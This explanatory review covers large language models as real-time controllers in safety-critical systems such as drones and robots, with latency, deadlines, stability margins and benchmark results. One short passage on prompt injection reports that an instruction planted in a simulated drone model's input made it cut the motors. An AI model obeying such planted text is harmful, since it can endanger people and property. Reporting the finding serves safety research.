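# Large Language Models as Real-Time Decision-Makers in Safety-Critical Control Systems

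## What does it mean to put a language model in a control loop?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that produces text one token, or word fragment, at a time. Most people know these models from chatbots, where a slow or odd reply does little harm. Engineers are now also connecting them to drones, vehicles, industrial plants and power grids, where the output changes what a machine does next. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys this work and describes a basic conflict between slow models whose output varies and machines that need control engineers can prove stable.

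Many of these machines are safety-critical. Knight's *Safety Critical Systems* gives the usual definition of a safety-critical system as one whose failure could kill people, destroy significant property or damage the environment. Medical devices, aircraft flight control and nuclear systems are standard examples. Whether a system qualifies depends as much on its surroundings as on its software. A program that flies a palm-sized drone in an empty corridor is hardly safety-critical, but it becomes so when it flies a heavy drone over a crowd.

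### The loop and its layers

A control loop repeatedly measures the state of a system, chooses an action and applies it. For example, a small four-rotor drone might fly down an office corridor at 2 metres per second, with the instruction to go to the far end and see whether the fire door is shut. Engineers usually use separate layers of control to keep the drone level, take it from one point to the next and work out what the instruction requires, because these jobs run at very different speeds.

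The inner loop keeps the drone stable. It consists of several controllers. According to the documentation of PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, a controller generally takes a setpoint (the value to reach) and a measurement, and outputs a correction. PX4's *Controller Diagrams* show how these controllers nest. Suppose a draught pushes the drone 10 centimetres towards the left wall. The position controller turns that error into a velocity to the right. The velocity controller compares this with the actual velocity and outputs an acceleration, which the software converts into a tilt and a thrust. The attitude controller turns the error in tilt into a rate of rotation, and the rate controller uses that rate and the gyroscope's measurement to produce commands for the motors.

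ArduPilot, the other main open-source autopilot, runs a multirotor's position loop 50 times a second (50 Hz), its velocity loop at 100 Hz, and its attitude and rate loops at 400 Hz, according to the code analysis in *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (Konapalli, Ben Othmane and colleagues, 2025). At 400 Hz, the corridor drone moves 5 millimetres between attitude corrections. *Model Predictive Path-Following Control for a Quadrotor* (2025) gives 500 Hz for the Crazyflie, a very small research drone.

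A layer above the inner loop orders the steps of a task, such as taking off, flying to the next waypoint, hovering and turning the camera, and checks that each has finished. It acts mainly when a step ends, which is once every two seconds with a waypoint every four metres. The PX4 documentation gives no rate for its navigator, only that it runs considerably slower than the motion sensors, which publish at 250 Hz.

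The top layer interprets the task. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) describes software through which language models fly drones, and places the model mostly in this layer, on a timescale of seconds. Du and Chan put the timescale at seconds to minutes. If a model takes five seconds to reply, ArduPilot's attitude loop runs 2,000 times in that period.

### Hard and soft deadlines

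A deadline is the time after which even a good decision is useless or dangerous. *Real-Time Parallel Programming* (2023) makes the usual distinction between hard deadlines, which a system fails if it misses, and soft deadlines, which it can miss and still work acceptably, though less well. Suppose a drone is flying at 2 metres per second towards a shut fire door, its camera first shows the door from 6 metres away, and it needs 1 metre to brake. The drone must start braking within 2.5 seconds of that image, which is a hard deadline. The deadline for sending the operator a photograph of the door is soft.

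Some control loops remain stable even when the controller misses some deadlines. *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints* (2021) analyses "weakly hard" systems, in which the misses must keep to a limited pattern, such as no more than one in any ten cycles. The analysis needs a known limit on the misses, which a good average response time does not provide. A robot whose controller usually answers in 0.3 seconds but takes 8 seconds once an hour will eventually hit a door.

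### How a model produces an answer

Such a limit is hard to give for a language model because it generates text one token at a time. At each step, the model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it and runs the model again, until it picks an end marker. Each step takes roughly the same time, so latency, the time from a request to the response, grows with the length of the answer.

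For one test condition in *Realtime-Bench*, a set of timed game and web tasks, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) calculate the delay by dividing the number of tokens generated by a speed of 64 tokens per second, which they consider broadly typical. At that speed, an action with a sentence or two of reasoning takes about one second. A thousand tokens of reasoning take nearly 16 seconds, during which the corridor drone travels 31 metres.

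An engineer can't know in advance how long a model's answer will be. The model may generate forty tokens for one camera image and two thousand for the next. The engineer can cap the length, but then the answer may break off before it contains an action. In the tests by Tang and colleagues, the software substitutes "wait" in that case, which prevents a collision with a closed door only if "wait" also means "stop". The computer also takes time to process the input before the first new token appears. The software that Ramos Silva and Burke built sends about 23,000 tokens of function descriptions with every request. Running the model in a data centre adds network and queueing delays.

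*The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes latency from action age, which is the time from the observation behind an action to the moment the action takes effect. Action age exceeds latency whenever the machine cannot apply a finished answer immediately. It is the more useful measure for safety because whether an action is safe depends on conditions when it takes effect.

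The same input can also lead to different answers, usually because of sampling. As Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains, the software draws the next token at random according to the probabilities. One different token early on can change the rest of the answer. Engineers can remove this randomness by setting a parameter called temperature to 0, which makes the software always take the most probable token. Even then, answers from online services vary. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) attributes this to rounding combined with the way servers group requests. Computers round intermediate results, so the order of additions slightly affects a sum, and that order can change with the number of requests a server processes together. When two tokens are almost tied, the tiny difference can change which one ranks first.

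Engineers can remove this variation. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports that outputs repeated token for token when each request was sent alone and the reuse of earlier computations was switched off. Shared servers can instead use arithmetic whose result does not depend on the grouping, but *LLM-42* (2026) finds that this slows them substantially. A drone that carries its own model and handles one request at a time could therefore get repeatable answers more easily than one that calls a shared service. Repeatability may be of little use in flight, however, because it means giving the same answer to the same input, and a camera almost never delivers the same image twice.

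### Five roles for a model

Some uses of language models in control engineering lie outside the loop. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) describes at length how models help engineers design controllers. The model finishes this work before the machine starts, so people have time to check the result. Inside the loop, a model can have five roles, which differ in what it decides and how often.

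A supervisor sets goals, limits or modes for the inner loop. In the corridor, it might lower the speed limit when people appear ahead. For a single machine, Du and Chan's formula for this arrangement reduces to u(t) = κ(x(t), θ). The fast controller κ computes the command u from the current state x every few milliseconds, and θ is the latest settings from the model. The model updates θ every few seconds or minutes. If a call fails, the old settings remain in use. *UAVGENT* (2026) applies the idea to a group of drones. A person gives an occasional command such as "Follow the red car", the model checks and corrects at fixed intervals, and a conventional controller runs continuously underneath.

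A model acting as commander gives orders through tool calls. Engineers provide a list of functions, such as "take off" or "fly to this point", and the model returns the name of a function with its arguments. Other software carries out the order and reports back, and the model then produces the next call, typically some seconds later. Ramos Silva and Burke give the model 98 functions. When it flies a mission command by command, it also does the work of the sequencing layer, where they found it fails most often. One reason is that a language model has no clock and can let time pass only by making another call. They conclude that anything with a deadline belongs in code beneath the model.

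In a direct controller, the text the model generates is the next action, such as "left", "climb" or "brake". Pan and colleagues test language models this way in video games that keep running while the model computes. Each action stays active until the next one arrives, so the machine gets one decision per response, which for ordinary language models means one every second or two at best. Du and Chan classify control at millisecond intervals as infeasible for language models. A direct controller on the corridor drone could choose headings and speeds but could not keep the aircraft level.

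A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns images and an instruction directly into motor commands. According to Du and Chan, Google's RT-2, an early VLA for robots, operates on a sub-second timescale. That allows more than one command a second, but far fewer than a drone's inner loop needs.

A structured decision model returns a probability for each option on a fixed list and writes no text, so its latency does not grow with the length of an answer. The models that Pan and colleagues tested all responded in less than a second on average. But someone has to write the list beforehand, and if it contains only "continue", "slow down" and "stop", the model cannot choose to turn round.

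Du and Chan argue that formal guarantees weaken as the model gets closer to the motors. A model that acts as a supervisor leaves a proven inner loop in place, whereas they find essentially no formal guarantee for RT-2. This pattern in the literature they reviewed seems plausible, but even the supervisor case rests on an assumption. They reason that if the inner loop tolerates disturbances and the model's error stays within limits, the whole system stays within limits too. They call this "a design template, not a theorem", and regard the lack of stability proofs as the field's central open problem.

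### What the model adds, and what can go wrong

Engineers accept these drawbacks mainly because a language model takes instructions in ordinary language. With a conventional autopilot, somebody has to translate "see whether the fire door is shut" into coordinates and modes. The programmer of a conventional system also has to foresee each situation, and hardly anyone will have written a rule for a ladder across the corridor and a handwritten note that sends people through the next room. A model that has learned from large amounts of text and images may well handle that situation. It may well also handle rules written for people, such as door signs, site regulations and traffic law.

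Tang and colleagues' comparison with humans gives some support to this. On web tasks with a running clock, such as auctions and ticket sales, the best model succeeded in 52.2% of attempts and human participants in 7.3%. They attribute the gap to the model taking in detailed instructions quickly, while people need time to understand unfamiliar rules. The participants were recruited from an online platform, and trained operators would presumably have done better. In the games, which demand quick reactions more than reading, humans reached 72.0% and the best model 31.7%. Flying down a corridor requires some quick reaction and some interpretation of instructions.

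A language model can handle almost any input, but this ability also brings errors that a conventional controller does not make. A hallucination is plausible output that the input or the facts do not support, such as a report that the fire door is shut when the image shows no door. Du and Chan treat hallucination mathematically as a disturbance, where the setting that the model supplies equals the ideal setting plus an error, and large errors are improbable. This works for a speed limit that is somewhat too high, but much less well for a choice of the wrong corridor, because that mistake has no natural size that an engineer could limit.

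Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input that the model follows as if it came from its operator. A drone that can follow a sign saying "use other door" can also follow a sign that someone put up to mislead it. Ramos Silva and Burke planted an instruction in the input of a model flying a simulated drone, telling it to cut the motors, and the model did so.

A language model in a control loop has to make decisions that are both timely and correct. A bad result alone does not show which requirement was missed. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026) gives the example of an inspection line, where a part reaches the diverter whether or not a decision has arrived, and points out that late decisions and poor ones need different remedies. For example, a faster computer does not help if the model misreads its input.

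When a decision is late or wrong, the machine's response depends largely on the layers below the model. If the model's last command was to fly to a point 3 metres ahead and the model then stops responding, the autopilot flies the drone there and hovers. If the last command was to fly forward at 2 metres per second, the drone keeps going until a timeout, a safety check or a collision stops it.

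## How late is too late for a decision?

An engineer can use a machine's speed, surroundings and control loop to calculate how much delay it can tolerate. To check whether a particular model is fast enough, the engineer also needs a figure for the model's delay, and that figure depends heavily on what they measure.

### Where the time goes

For a model in a data centre, latency is roughly

network + queue + reading the prompt + (tokens written × time per token).

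*Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) gives a similar breakdown for the server's share, with small extra terms for preparing the input and output. The server reads the whole prompt in parallel, so writing the answer usually takes longest. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026), an analysis of real requests, found that the median duration grew in proportion to answer length. Prompt length hardly affected the duration and mainly determined the wait for the first token.

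Suppose the network adds 0.1 seconds, the queue 0.2 and prompt processing 0.3. This 0.6-second delay matters little if the answer is a thousand tokens long, since generating it at 64 tokens per second takes about 16 seconds. But a ten-token answer takes only 0.16 seconds to generate, so the same delay makes up most of the 0.76-second total. Engineers who have already cut the answer to a bare command therefore have to look at the network, the queue and the prompt to reduce the delay further.

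Action age can be much longer than latency. A VLA typically predicts a batch of future actions from one image, and the robot performs them one after another, so the image is older by the time the robot performs the last action. *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the average age as L + (H − 1)/2 control steps for a robot that pauses while the model computes, where L is the latency in steps and H is the number of actions the robot performs from each batch. With steps of 50 milliseconds, a latency of 100 milliseconds and five actions per batch, the average age is four steps, or 200 milliseconds.

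Delays this short matter when objects move. In a simulator, Wen and colleagues had π0.5, a VLA from 2025, try to put a bowl on a plate moving at 10 centimetres per second. It succeeded in 71.5% of attempts with no latency and in 40.5% with 100 milliseconds of latency. Part of the drop came from the pauses, which made the arm fall behind the plate. The success rate for picking up a moving bowl fell less, from 86.5% to 74.0%. When the targets were almost still, even 200 milliseconds of latency changed success rates by only a few percentage points.

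*Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) recommends timing a model from when the camera takes its newest image to when the controller has the plan, on the deployment hardware under its normal load. A test on an idle graphics processor gives only a lower bound on this time, so it can rule a model out but cannot show that the model is fast enough.

### Slow responses and missing ones

The same paper uses the 95th percentile, the latency that 95% of responses stay below. An average can hide the rare late response that causes a collision.

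*How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) measured the latency of models that direct a humanoid robot. GPT-4o mini, from 2024, had a median latency of 4.4 seconds per command and a 95th percentile of 13.0 seconds. Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2025, had a median of 5.9 seconds and a 95th percentile of 8.5 seconds. With a ten-second deadline, Gemini would be the better choice even though its median latency is higher. If a robot sent GPT-4o mini a request every 15 seconds, about 12 of its 240 requests each hour would take longer than 13 seconds.

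Latency can also grow during a mission. In one run with Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025), the server reprocessed the whole conversation at every turn, and median latency rose from 17.6 seconds in early turns to 85.0 seconds in late ones. A short test before take-off would not have shown this increase.

Measurements can't establish an upper bound on the response time of a model in the cloud, partly because requests may wait in a queue. In the simplest queueing model, the average response time equals the processing time divided by the idle share of the server's capacity. If the server is busy half the time, a response takes on average twice the processing time, as *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* notes. By the same formula, it takes ten times the processing time if the server is busy 90% of the time. The customer can't see or control how busy the server is. *What Limits Agentic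 Systems Efficiency?* (2025) found that latency varied by a factor of up to 69 even with the question and the number of output tokens fixed. Paying for priority reduced the variation.

Service contracts do not guarantee that every answer will arrive on time. Google's *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement* sets a monthly target of 99% for meeting its latency goal, but only for customers who pay for reserved capacity. If Google misses the target, the customer receives financial credits. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* excludes internet problems outside Amazon's own service, which will be common for a moving machine with a radio link. A cloud model may well answer in time for months, but the machine still needs something safe to do when no answer comes. *When Do LLM Agents Help?* (2026) describes such a fallback for a model that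 adjusts how computers near the road schedule vehicles' tasks. The model's calls took 3.0 seconds on average and 4.3 seconds at the 95th percentile. When an answer is late, the scheduler keeps the last settings or returns to a default.

Running the model on the machine itself avoids delays from the network and other customers' requests, but the model then competes with the machine's own software for the same chip. *EdgePace* (2026) ran models on Jetson boards, small computers that many robots carry, alongside the sensing and control software of a simulated robot with a deadline of 40 milliseconds. On one board, just running a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images as well as text, delayed the robot's fast control loop so much that it missed about 35% of its deadlines. Better scheduling reduced this to 7.5%.

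### The distance a machine covers

While a decision is pending, the machine travels a distance equal to its speed times the action age. A car at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) covers 15 metres in 0.5 seconds and 90 metres in 3 seconds.

The car also needs room to brake. At speed v and deceleration a, the braking distance is v²/2a. With firm braking of 7 metres per second squared, that is 64 metres at 30 metres per second. If the camera first shows a stationary obstacle at distance s, the longest acceptable delay is

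t = (s − v²/2a) / v.

For an obstacle 100 metres away, this gives an acceptable delay of 1.2 seconds. At half the speed, the braking distance falls to 16 metres and the acceptable delay rises to 5.6 seconds, nearly five times as long. Many engineers could not gain that much by speeding up the model. An oncoming vehicle would shorten these times because the gap closes faster.

### The delay a feedback loop tolerates

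If the model itself continually corrects an error, delay can also make the machine unstable. Suppose a drone swings from side to side in a corridor and the model pushes it back towards the middle. If each push arrives half a swing late, it pushes the drone further off course, and the swings grow.

Control engineers calculate the limit from two properties of the loop. The crossover frequency ω is the frequency at which the loop responds to an oscillation with a correction exactly as large as the error. The phase margin φ is the extra lag, expressed as an angle of the cycle, that the loop can take at this frequency before its corrections start to reinforce the error. A delay of τ seconds leaves the size of the correction unchanged and adds a lag of ωτ. The loop reaches the edge of stability when ωτ equals φ, so the longest tolerable delay, or delay margin, is

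τ = φ / ω.

A loop with a phase margin of 60 degrees (1.05 radians) and a crossover frequency of 10 radians per second tolerates about 0.1 seconds of delay. An ordinary language model that takes a second or more is far too slow for such a loop. With the same phase margin and a delay of 3 seconds, the crossover frequency has to stay below 0.35 radians per second, which corresponds to one oscillation in 18 seconds. That might be fast enough to control the temperature of a large tank.

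This calculation assumes a linear loop with one crossover frequency and a constant delay. At the limit, the machine oscillates without settling, so engineers keep the delay well below it. A supervisor mostly avoids this instability because the inner loop makes its corrections from fresh measurements. The distance limit still applies, because a stable inner loop will fly a drone into a wall if the new instruction comes too late. A supervisor that keeps adjusting its settings in response to the results also forms a second, slower loop with its own delay margin.

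### Three models advising a drone

*Stress-Query and Temporal Reliability of Vision-Language Models* (Sodre, Barcelona and colleagues, 2026) applies the distance limit to a simulated drone. A conventional program looks for lines and gates in the camera image 30 to 50 times a second and sends velocity commands to the autopilot. Every 5 to 30 seconds it also sends an image to a VLM, whose advice should help when markers are damaged or ambiguous. The program discards any answer that does not follow the required format. While it waits for an answer, the program slows the drone. It also stores earlier positions so the drone can turn back if it has flown past the place the answer refers to.

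The corridor leaves room for an error of about 2.5 metres. At 0.5 metres per second, the drone covers that distance in 5 seconds, so Sodre and colleagues expect stable flight if the model answers within that time. They tested three small open models from 2024 on a desktop computer and on a laptop with half the graphics memory. They call the desktop "cloud", but it ran the models locally and added no network delay.

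| Computer | Model (parameters) | Mean latency | Largest position error | Answers in the right format | Missions completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop | Moondream (1.8 billion) | 0.7 s | 0.80 m | 14.5% | 95.0% |
| Desktop | LLaVA-Llama3 (8 billion) | 3.3 s | 0.80 m | 99.5% | 100% |
| Desktop | Llama 3.2 Vision (11 billion) | 3.3 s | 0.80 m | 100% | 100% |
| Laptop | Moondream (1.8 billion) | 2.4 s | 0.75 m | 16.5% | 80.0% |
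| Laptop | LLaVA-Llama3 (8 billion) | 11.5 s | 14.56 m | 99.2% | 40.0% |
| Laptop | Llama 3.2 Vision (11 billion) | 31.4 s | 35.19 m | 100% | 31.2% |

The results fit the boundary. The four combinations below 5 seconds completed at least 80% of their missions, and the two above it completed at most 40%. Llama 3.2 Vision gives the clearest comparison because its output followed the required format every time on both computers. On the laptop, where it ran short of graphics memory, it took almost ten times as long and its success rate fell from 100% to 31.2%. *Selective ROM Weight Storage for Responsive LLM Control on Edge Robots* (2026) also found a threshold in simulated robot tasks. Completion stayed near 88% up to five times the fastest latency, then dropped to 52% at ten times and 28% at twenty times.

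The formula only roughly predicts how far the drone strays. A drone flying at 0.5 metres per second covers 15.7 metres in 31.4 seconds, but the largest error was 35 metres. Backlogs may explain some of the difference. If the program sends an image every 5 or 10 seconds to a model that takes 31 seconds to answer, requests pile up and the answers are based on older images than the latency suggests.

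The boundary also depends on a very low speed. At 5 metres per second, still modest for a drone, it shrinks to 2.5 / 5 = 0.5 seconds, and none of the six combinations would meet it. Even 0.5 seconds is too long, because the formula leaves out braking. A drone that decelerates at 5 metres per second squared needs the entire 2.5 metres to stop from that speed, so it would have no time to wait for advice.

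Speed alone does not explain Moondream's success. About 85% of its answers were malformed and the program discarded them, yet the drone completed 95% of its missions on the desktop and 80% on the laptop. Most of this success was therefore due to the deterministic controller, which flew the drone with hardly any usable advice. The controller probably does not explain all of it. Sodre and colleagues also report that conventional vision without a model completed no missions under visual stress, so the few valid answers may have helped at the right moments. The slowing down and turning back may have helped too. Sodre and colleagues do not report a run with those functions switched on and the model switched off, which would show how much the model contributed.

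The percentages are somewhat doubtful. Sodre and colleagues describe six query intervals with five repetitions each, or thirty runs per combination, but no whole number of successes out of thirty gives 95.0% or 31.2%. Those figures would fit nineteen out of twenty and five out of sixteen, so the number of runs probably varied. The recommended model is also inconsistent, being the mid-sized one in the abstract and the smallest in the conclusion. The large gap between fast and slow combinations probably holds despite these problems, but the difference between 95% and 100% means little.

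### Tests that stop the clock

Many evaluations don't measure the effect of delay because the simulator waits for the model. Pan and colleagues warn that scores from games that pause this way may not predict live performance. In *Reflex First, Reflect Later*, Zheng, Mao and colleagues (2025) measured the difference in a simulator where an agent rescues objects from fires, floods and wind. The simulator runs at 30 frames per second, so before the agent could act, they advanced the world 30 frames for each second the model had taken. A 13-second decision uses up about 390 frames of a fire episode, which lasts at most 1,500.

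Their paper, since updated with models from 2026, gives the share of the objects' value that each agent saved. These are some of the results for fire, with latencies averaged over all three hazards:

| Agent (year of model) | Latency | Clock paused | Clock running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rules, no model | 0.0 s | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| GPT-3.5 (2022) | 2.5 s | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 4.0 s | 0.73 | 0.35 |
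| Gemini 3.5 Flash (2026) | 5.9 s | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) | 9.8 s | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 13.1 s | 0.77 | 0.10 |

With the clock paused, every model beat the simple rules by a wide margin, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first. With the clock running, Claude came last of these six, GPT-3.5 came first, and the simple rules matched GPT-5. GPT-5 ran at its lowest reasoning setting, so more reasoning would presumably have slowed it further. The method is harsh in one respect, because the agent stands still during every decision, whereas a real machine could often continue its previous action. The latencies also depend partly on the state of the providers' servers on the days of the test.

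Zheng and colleagues then let a model plan several steps ahead while a second process checked the plan in the background, so the agent seldom had to wait. The agent's average score over all three hazards was 0.44, compared with 0.25 for plain GPT-3.5. Part of this gain came from training the agent's GPT-3.5 model on 1,000 expert examples, which alone raised the score to 0.35.

Longer reasoning can make a model complete fewer tasks even when deadlines are minutes away. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2025 as assistants on a simulated smartphone. In one of the timed scenarios, the assistant asks colleagues who will order a cab and has to order one itself if nobody replies within three minutes. The simulated clock advances by the time the model takes to generate its answers. GPT-5 completed 5.2% of the timed scenarios with minimal reasoning, 2.3% with low and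 none with high. On tasks that require a long series of actions but set no deadline, its completion rate rose with more reasoning, from 31.9% with minimal to 52.7% with low and 69.2% with high.

When Froger and colleagues instead counted every action as taking one second, GPT-5 with high reasoning rose from 0% to 34.4% and Claude 4 Sonnet from 8.1% to 26.7%. Delay thus accounts for much of the failure, though most attempts still failed without it. Some scenarios require several actions at almost the same moment, which the test software cannot perform. One exception to the pattern is that Claude 4 Sonnet scored about the same with extended reasoning (8.5%) as without. Live performance would probably be worse than all these figures, because the clock excludes time lost to server errors. Meta Superintelligence Labs' *ARE* (2025), an earlier report on the same benchmark, mentions lower scores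 in real-time runs, largely because of providers' rate limits.

Newer models also act less safely when the world keeps moving while they decide. *RT-Safe* (Xu, Ren et al., 2026) tested eight models from 2026, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on guiding a simulated delivery robot through city streets. On identical routes, the robot reached its destination in 91.3% of runs with the world paused during decisions and 94.1% with it running. With the world running, however, the share of runs without any collision, hazard or traffic violation fell from 19.8% to 0.7%, and collisions rose from 3.3 to 40.7 per run. The models' average latencies ranged from 4.9 to 40.4 seconds.

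The twelvefold rise in collisions exaggerates the danger. About 34 of the 40.7 collisions per run happened while the robot stood still waiting for the model's decision. Real pedestrians would usually walk around a stationary robot, and the simulator can count one lasting contact several times. Collisions during the robot's own movements are better evidence of outdated decisions, and they rose from 3.3 to 6.4 per run. The models also made more decisions when the simulation kept running as they deliberated, partly because their instructions then advised shorter moves, so the number of these collisions per decision rose by about half.

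Xu and colleagues also raised the models' reasoning effort from the default to the highest setting they tested. Collisions during movement fell from 6.4 to 5.9 per run, but collisions during decisions rose from 34.3 to 56.1. Claude Fable 5.1 advanced 11% further with each decision but took nine times as long to make it.

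## Can models be made fast enough?

Pan and colleagues tested how much speed alone helps a model, using RealtimeBench, a set of 180 tasks in six kinds of video game (distinct from Tang and colleagues' Realtime-Bench). The games are Mario, Snake, Tetris, an obstacle run, a river shooter and a game in which a bird flaps through gaps between pipes. The model receives a text description of the game and picks one of the legal actions. They ran the same tasks with the game paused during each response and with the game running. The score measures progress towards a fixed target, which counts as 100.

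They compared two models under several clocks. GPT-6.1-sol is a reasoning model that took 19 seconds per response on average. Jev is a structured decision model that took 0.5 seconds. TypeSafe AI released it in September 2026, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026). These are the average scores over the six games:

| Game clock | GPT-6.1-sol | Jev |
|---|---|---|
| Paused during responses | 43.9 | 28.3 |
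| Live | 1.5 | 13.5 |
| 1.5 times faster | 1.5 | 10.9 |
| Twice as fast | 1.5 | 6.6 |

GPT-6.1-sol did better with the clock paused in every game except the river shooter. With the clock running, it achieved almost nothing. In the snake game, the snake moves 1.5 times a second and the model's median response took 14 seconds, so the model gave about one instruction for every 21 moves. Doubling the speed hardly lowered its score, presumably because it already had almost no influence on the game.

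Jev also lost half of its paused score, although it usually answered in about half a second. In one Snake game, a response took 0.82 seconds while the snake moved every 0.67 seconds. The turn was safe when the model saw the board, but the snake moved again before the turn took effect, and the turn killed it.

With the clock running, StartLux 27B had the highest average score of the thirteen models, 16.62, and took 0.82 seconds per response. The fastest model, JevK5 4B, took 0.25 seconds but scored 7.42. Once responses take less than a second, the quality of the decisions seems to matter more than saving another few tenths of a second. Rare slow responses also remain a problem. MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed, a language model its developer promotes for speed, had a median latency of 0.88 seconds in Mario, but one response in twenty took longer than 13.6 seconds. For Jev, one in twenty took longer than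 2.6 seconds.

### A slow teacher for a fast model

Pan and colleagues then used the slow model, GPT-6.1-sol, between games instead of during them. It studies recordings of Jev's failures, returns to saved moments in those games with the clock paused or slowed, and tries other actions. It drafts short rules from the results and revises them after Jev has played with them at its normal speed. The new rules replace the old ones only if they raise Jev's score on separate validation tasks. One rule for Mario is to release the jump button before jumping again. One for Snake is to keep an escape route open instead of chasing food into a dead end.

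Two rounds of this raised Jev's average on unseen test tasks from 13.51 to 24.19, with gains in all six games. The improvement depended on practice. After one round, Jev averaged 19.35 when both models practiced, but 13.08, slightly below its starting score, when the teacher wrote rules from the recordings alone.

The rules also helped models that were not involved in developing them. StartLux 4B doubled its score, from 12.22 to 25.05, although about four-fifths of that gain came from the obstacle run. StartLux 27B improved on average but got worse in two games. All these tests used the same six games, so they don't show whether the rules would help elsewhere.

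A drone cannot return to the moment before a crash and try something else, so engineers would have to run the practice in a simulator and check that the rules still work outside it. *System-One RSI* (2026) describes a similar scheme in which the reasoning model can also rewrite the conventional program that turns the fast model's answers into actions, or have the fast model retrained.

### Choosing from a list

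A structured decision model is fast because it processes the situation, question and options in a single pass, whereas an ordinary language model needs a separate pass for each token it generates. *System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 models on questions answered with yes or no, one of up to 255 options, or a level on a scale.

Engineers can use many ordinary language models in the same way. The software labels the options A, B, C and so on, stops where the answer would begin, and reads the probability of each label as the next token. If z_k is the logarithm of that probability for label k, the option receives

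p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

Suppose the model assigns A a probability of 0.30, B 0.15 and C 0.05, with the rest spread over tokens that are not labels. Dividing each label's probability by their total, 0.50, gives 60%, 30% and 10%.

OpenAI offers its GPT-6 Luna model both as an ordinary language model and through an interface that returns only such probabilities. Chen and colleagues measured a median latency of 1.28 seconds for the ordinary model and 0.14 seconds for the interface, though they called the two through different services, which may explain part of the gap. On 87 kinds of one-off decision, such as whether a message is a phishing attempt, accuracy was 71.2% for the ordinary model and 68.6% for the interface. Jev reached 72.6% in 0.32 seconds, and Claude Opus 5.5, which reasons before it answers, reached 81.1% in 2.3 seconds.

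An engineer can use the probabilities to let a machine act only above a threshold, say 0.9, and slow down otherwise. This works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that options rated at 0.9 are right about nine times in ten. Chen and colleagues assess the probabilities with the Brier score, the sum over all options of (p − t)², where t is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. A perfect prediction scores 0 and a completely confident wrong one scores 2. Jev averaged 0.349. Gemma-4-31B, an ordinary open model, had a worse Brier score of 0.474, although its accuracy of 73.9% was slightly higher than Jev's. It gave its chosen option a probability of at least 0.999 on 87% of the questions, so a threshold of 0.9 would have stopped few of its errors.

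Decision models give up the ability to work through a problem before answering, which matters more when one decision leads to the next. Chen and colleagues also had models complete whole tasks in 127 simulated environments, including web shops, games and robot arms. Jev succeeded in 17.4% of attempts, compared with 32.9% for the best model, Gemma-4-31B. Accuracy on single steps was a poor predictor of success on whole tasks. Three models each chose the right step 67.8% of the time but completed 26.5%, 17.4% and 5.7% of the tasks. Chen and colleagues suggest that errors accumulate because each wrong step changes the situation for all later ones.

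Precise numerical control also seems to be a weakness. Jev failed all ten attempts to balance a pendulum on a moving cart and all ten with a double pendulum, even though the simulator paused for each answer. In *System One Models for Wireless Decision-Making* (2026), Jev matched language models at dividing a radio network's capacity according to an operator's stated intent and answered more than three times as fast, but it did worse than the stronger language models and numerical methods at selecting antennas.

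The other sacrifice is that the model can choose only from listed options, though the list can be very long for questions about where to go. In *Small Vision-Language Models Are Fast Self-Checking Pointing Decision Models* (Kim, 2026), a VLM scores every point on a 1,000 by 1,000 grid. A VLM normally writes a coordinate such as 143 digit by digit. Only 111 prefixes can come before a digit: the empty prefix, ten with one digit and a hundred with two. The software therefore feeds in all of them for both axes at once and multiplies the digit probabilities to get a probability for every coordinate. On a data-centre graphics processor, a model with 2 billion parameters took 40 milliseconds this way, compared with 83 to write the point. After training for the purpose, it also hit the target more often, in 73.3% of images compared with 68.7%.

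Kim then let such models steer a simulated drone towards a target in 80 episodes, with the simulator running in real time:

| Model and method | Time per decision, graphics processor | Targets reached | Time per decision, Raspberry Pi 5 | Targets reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion parameters, writes its answer | 0.20 s | 20.0 | 4.63 s | 4.7 |
| 0.8 billion parameters, scores options | 0.04 s | 19.0 | 2.14 s | 11.0 |
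| 2 billion parameters, writes its answer | 0.16 s | 30.0 | 16.94 s | 4.0 |
| 2 billion parameters, scores options | 0.07 s | 28.7 | 9.04 s | 3.0 |

Scoring options did not help on the graphics processor, because writing was already fast enough. Success began to fall only when decisions took longer than about 2 seconds. At the speed of the Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap, credit-card-sized computer, the smaller model did best because it stayed close to the 2-second limit. Some of the drop on the Pi came from smaller camera images, which made every model miss some targets.

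### Decision models on a drone's computer

*Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* (Michelson, Muric and colleagues, 2026) examines the slower decisions in a drone's mission. UAVBench contains 2,000 multiple-choice questions with seven options each. In one, a fixed-wing drone is searching for missing people near an airport. The crosswind is strengthening, satellite positioning is poor and the drone has 30% of its battery left. The right answer is to descend to 60 metres and adjust the spacing of the search pattern. Two of the wrong options break the altitude limits, and another sends the drone home too early.

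Michelson and colleagues ran four open decision models on a Mac and then tried to move them to a Qualcomm RB3, a development board small enough for a drone to carry:

| Model | Accuracy | Median time on the Mac | Result on the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| H2O Lightning 4B | 77.65% | 1.02 s | Ran, with a median of 16.8 s |
| Liquid d1 2B | 74.75% | 0.47 s | Conversion altered its probabilities |
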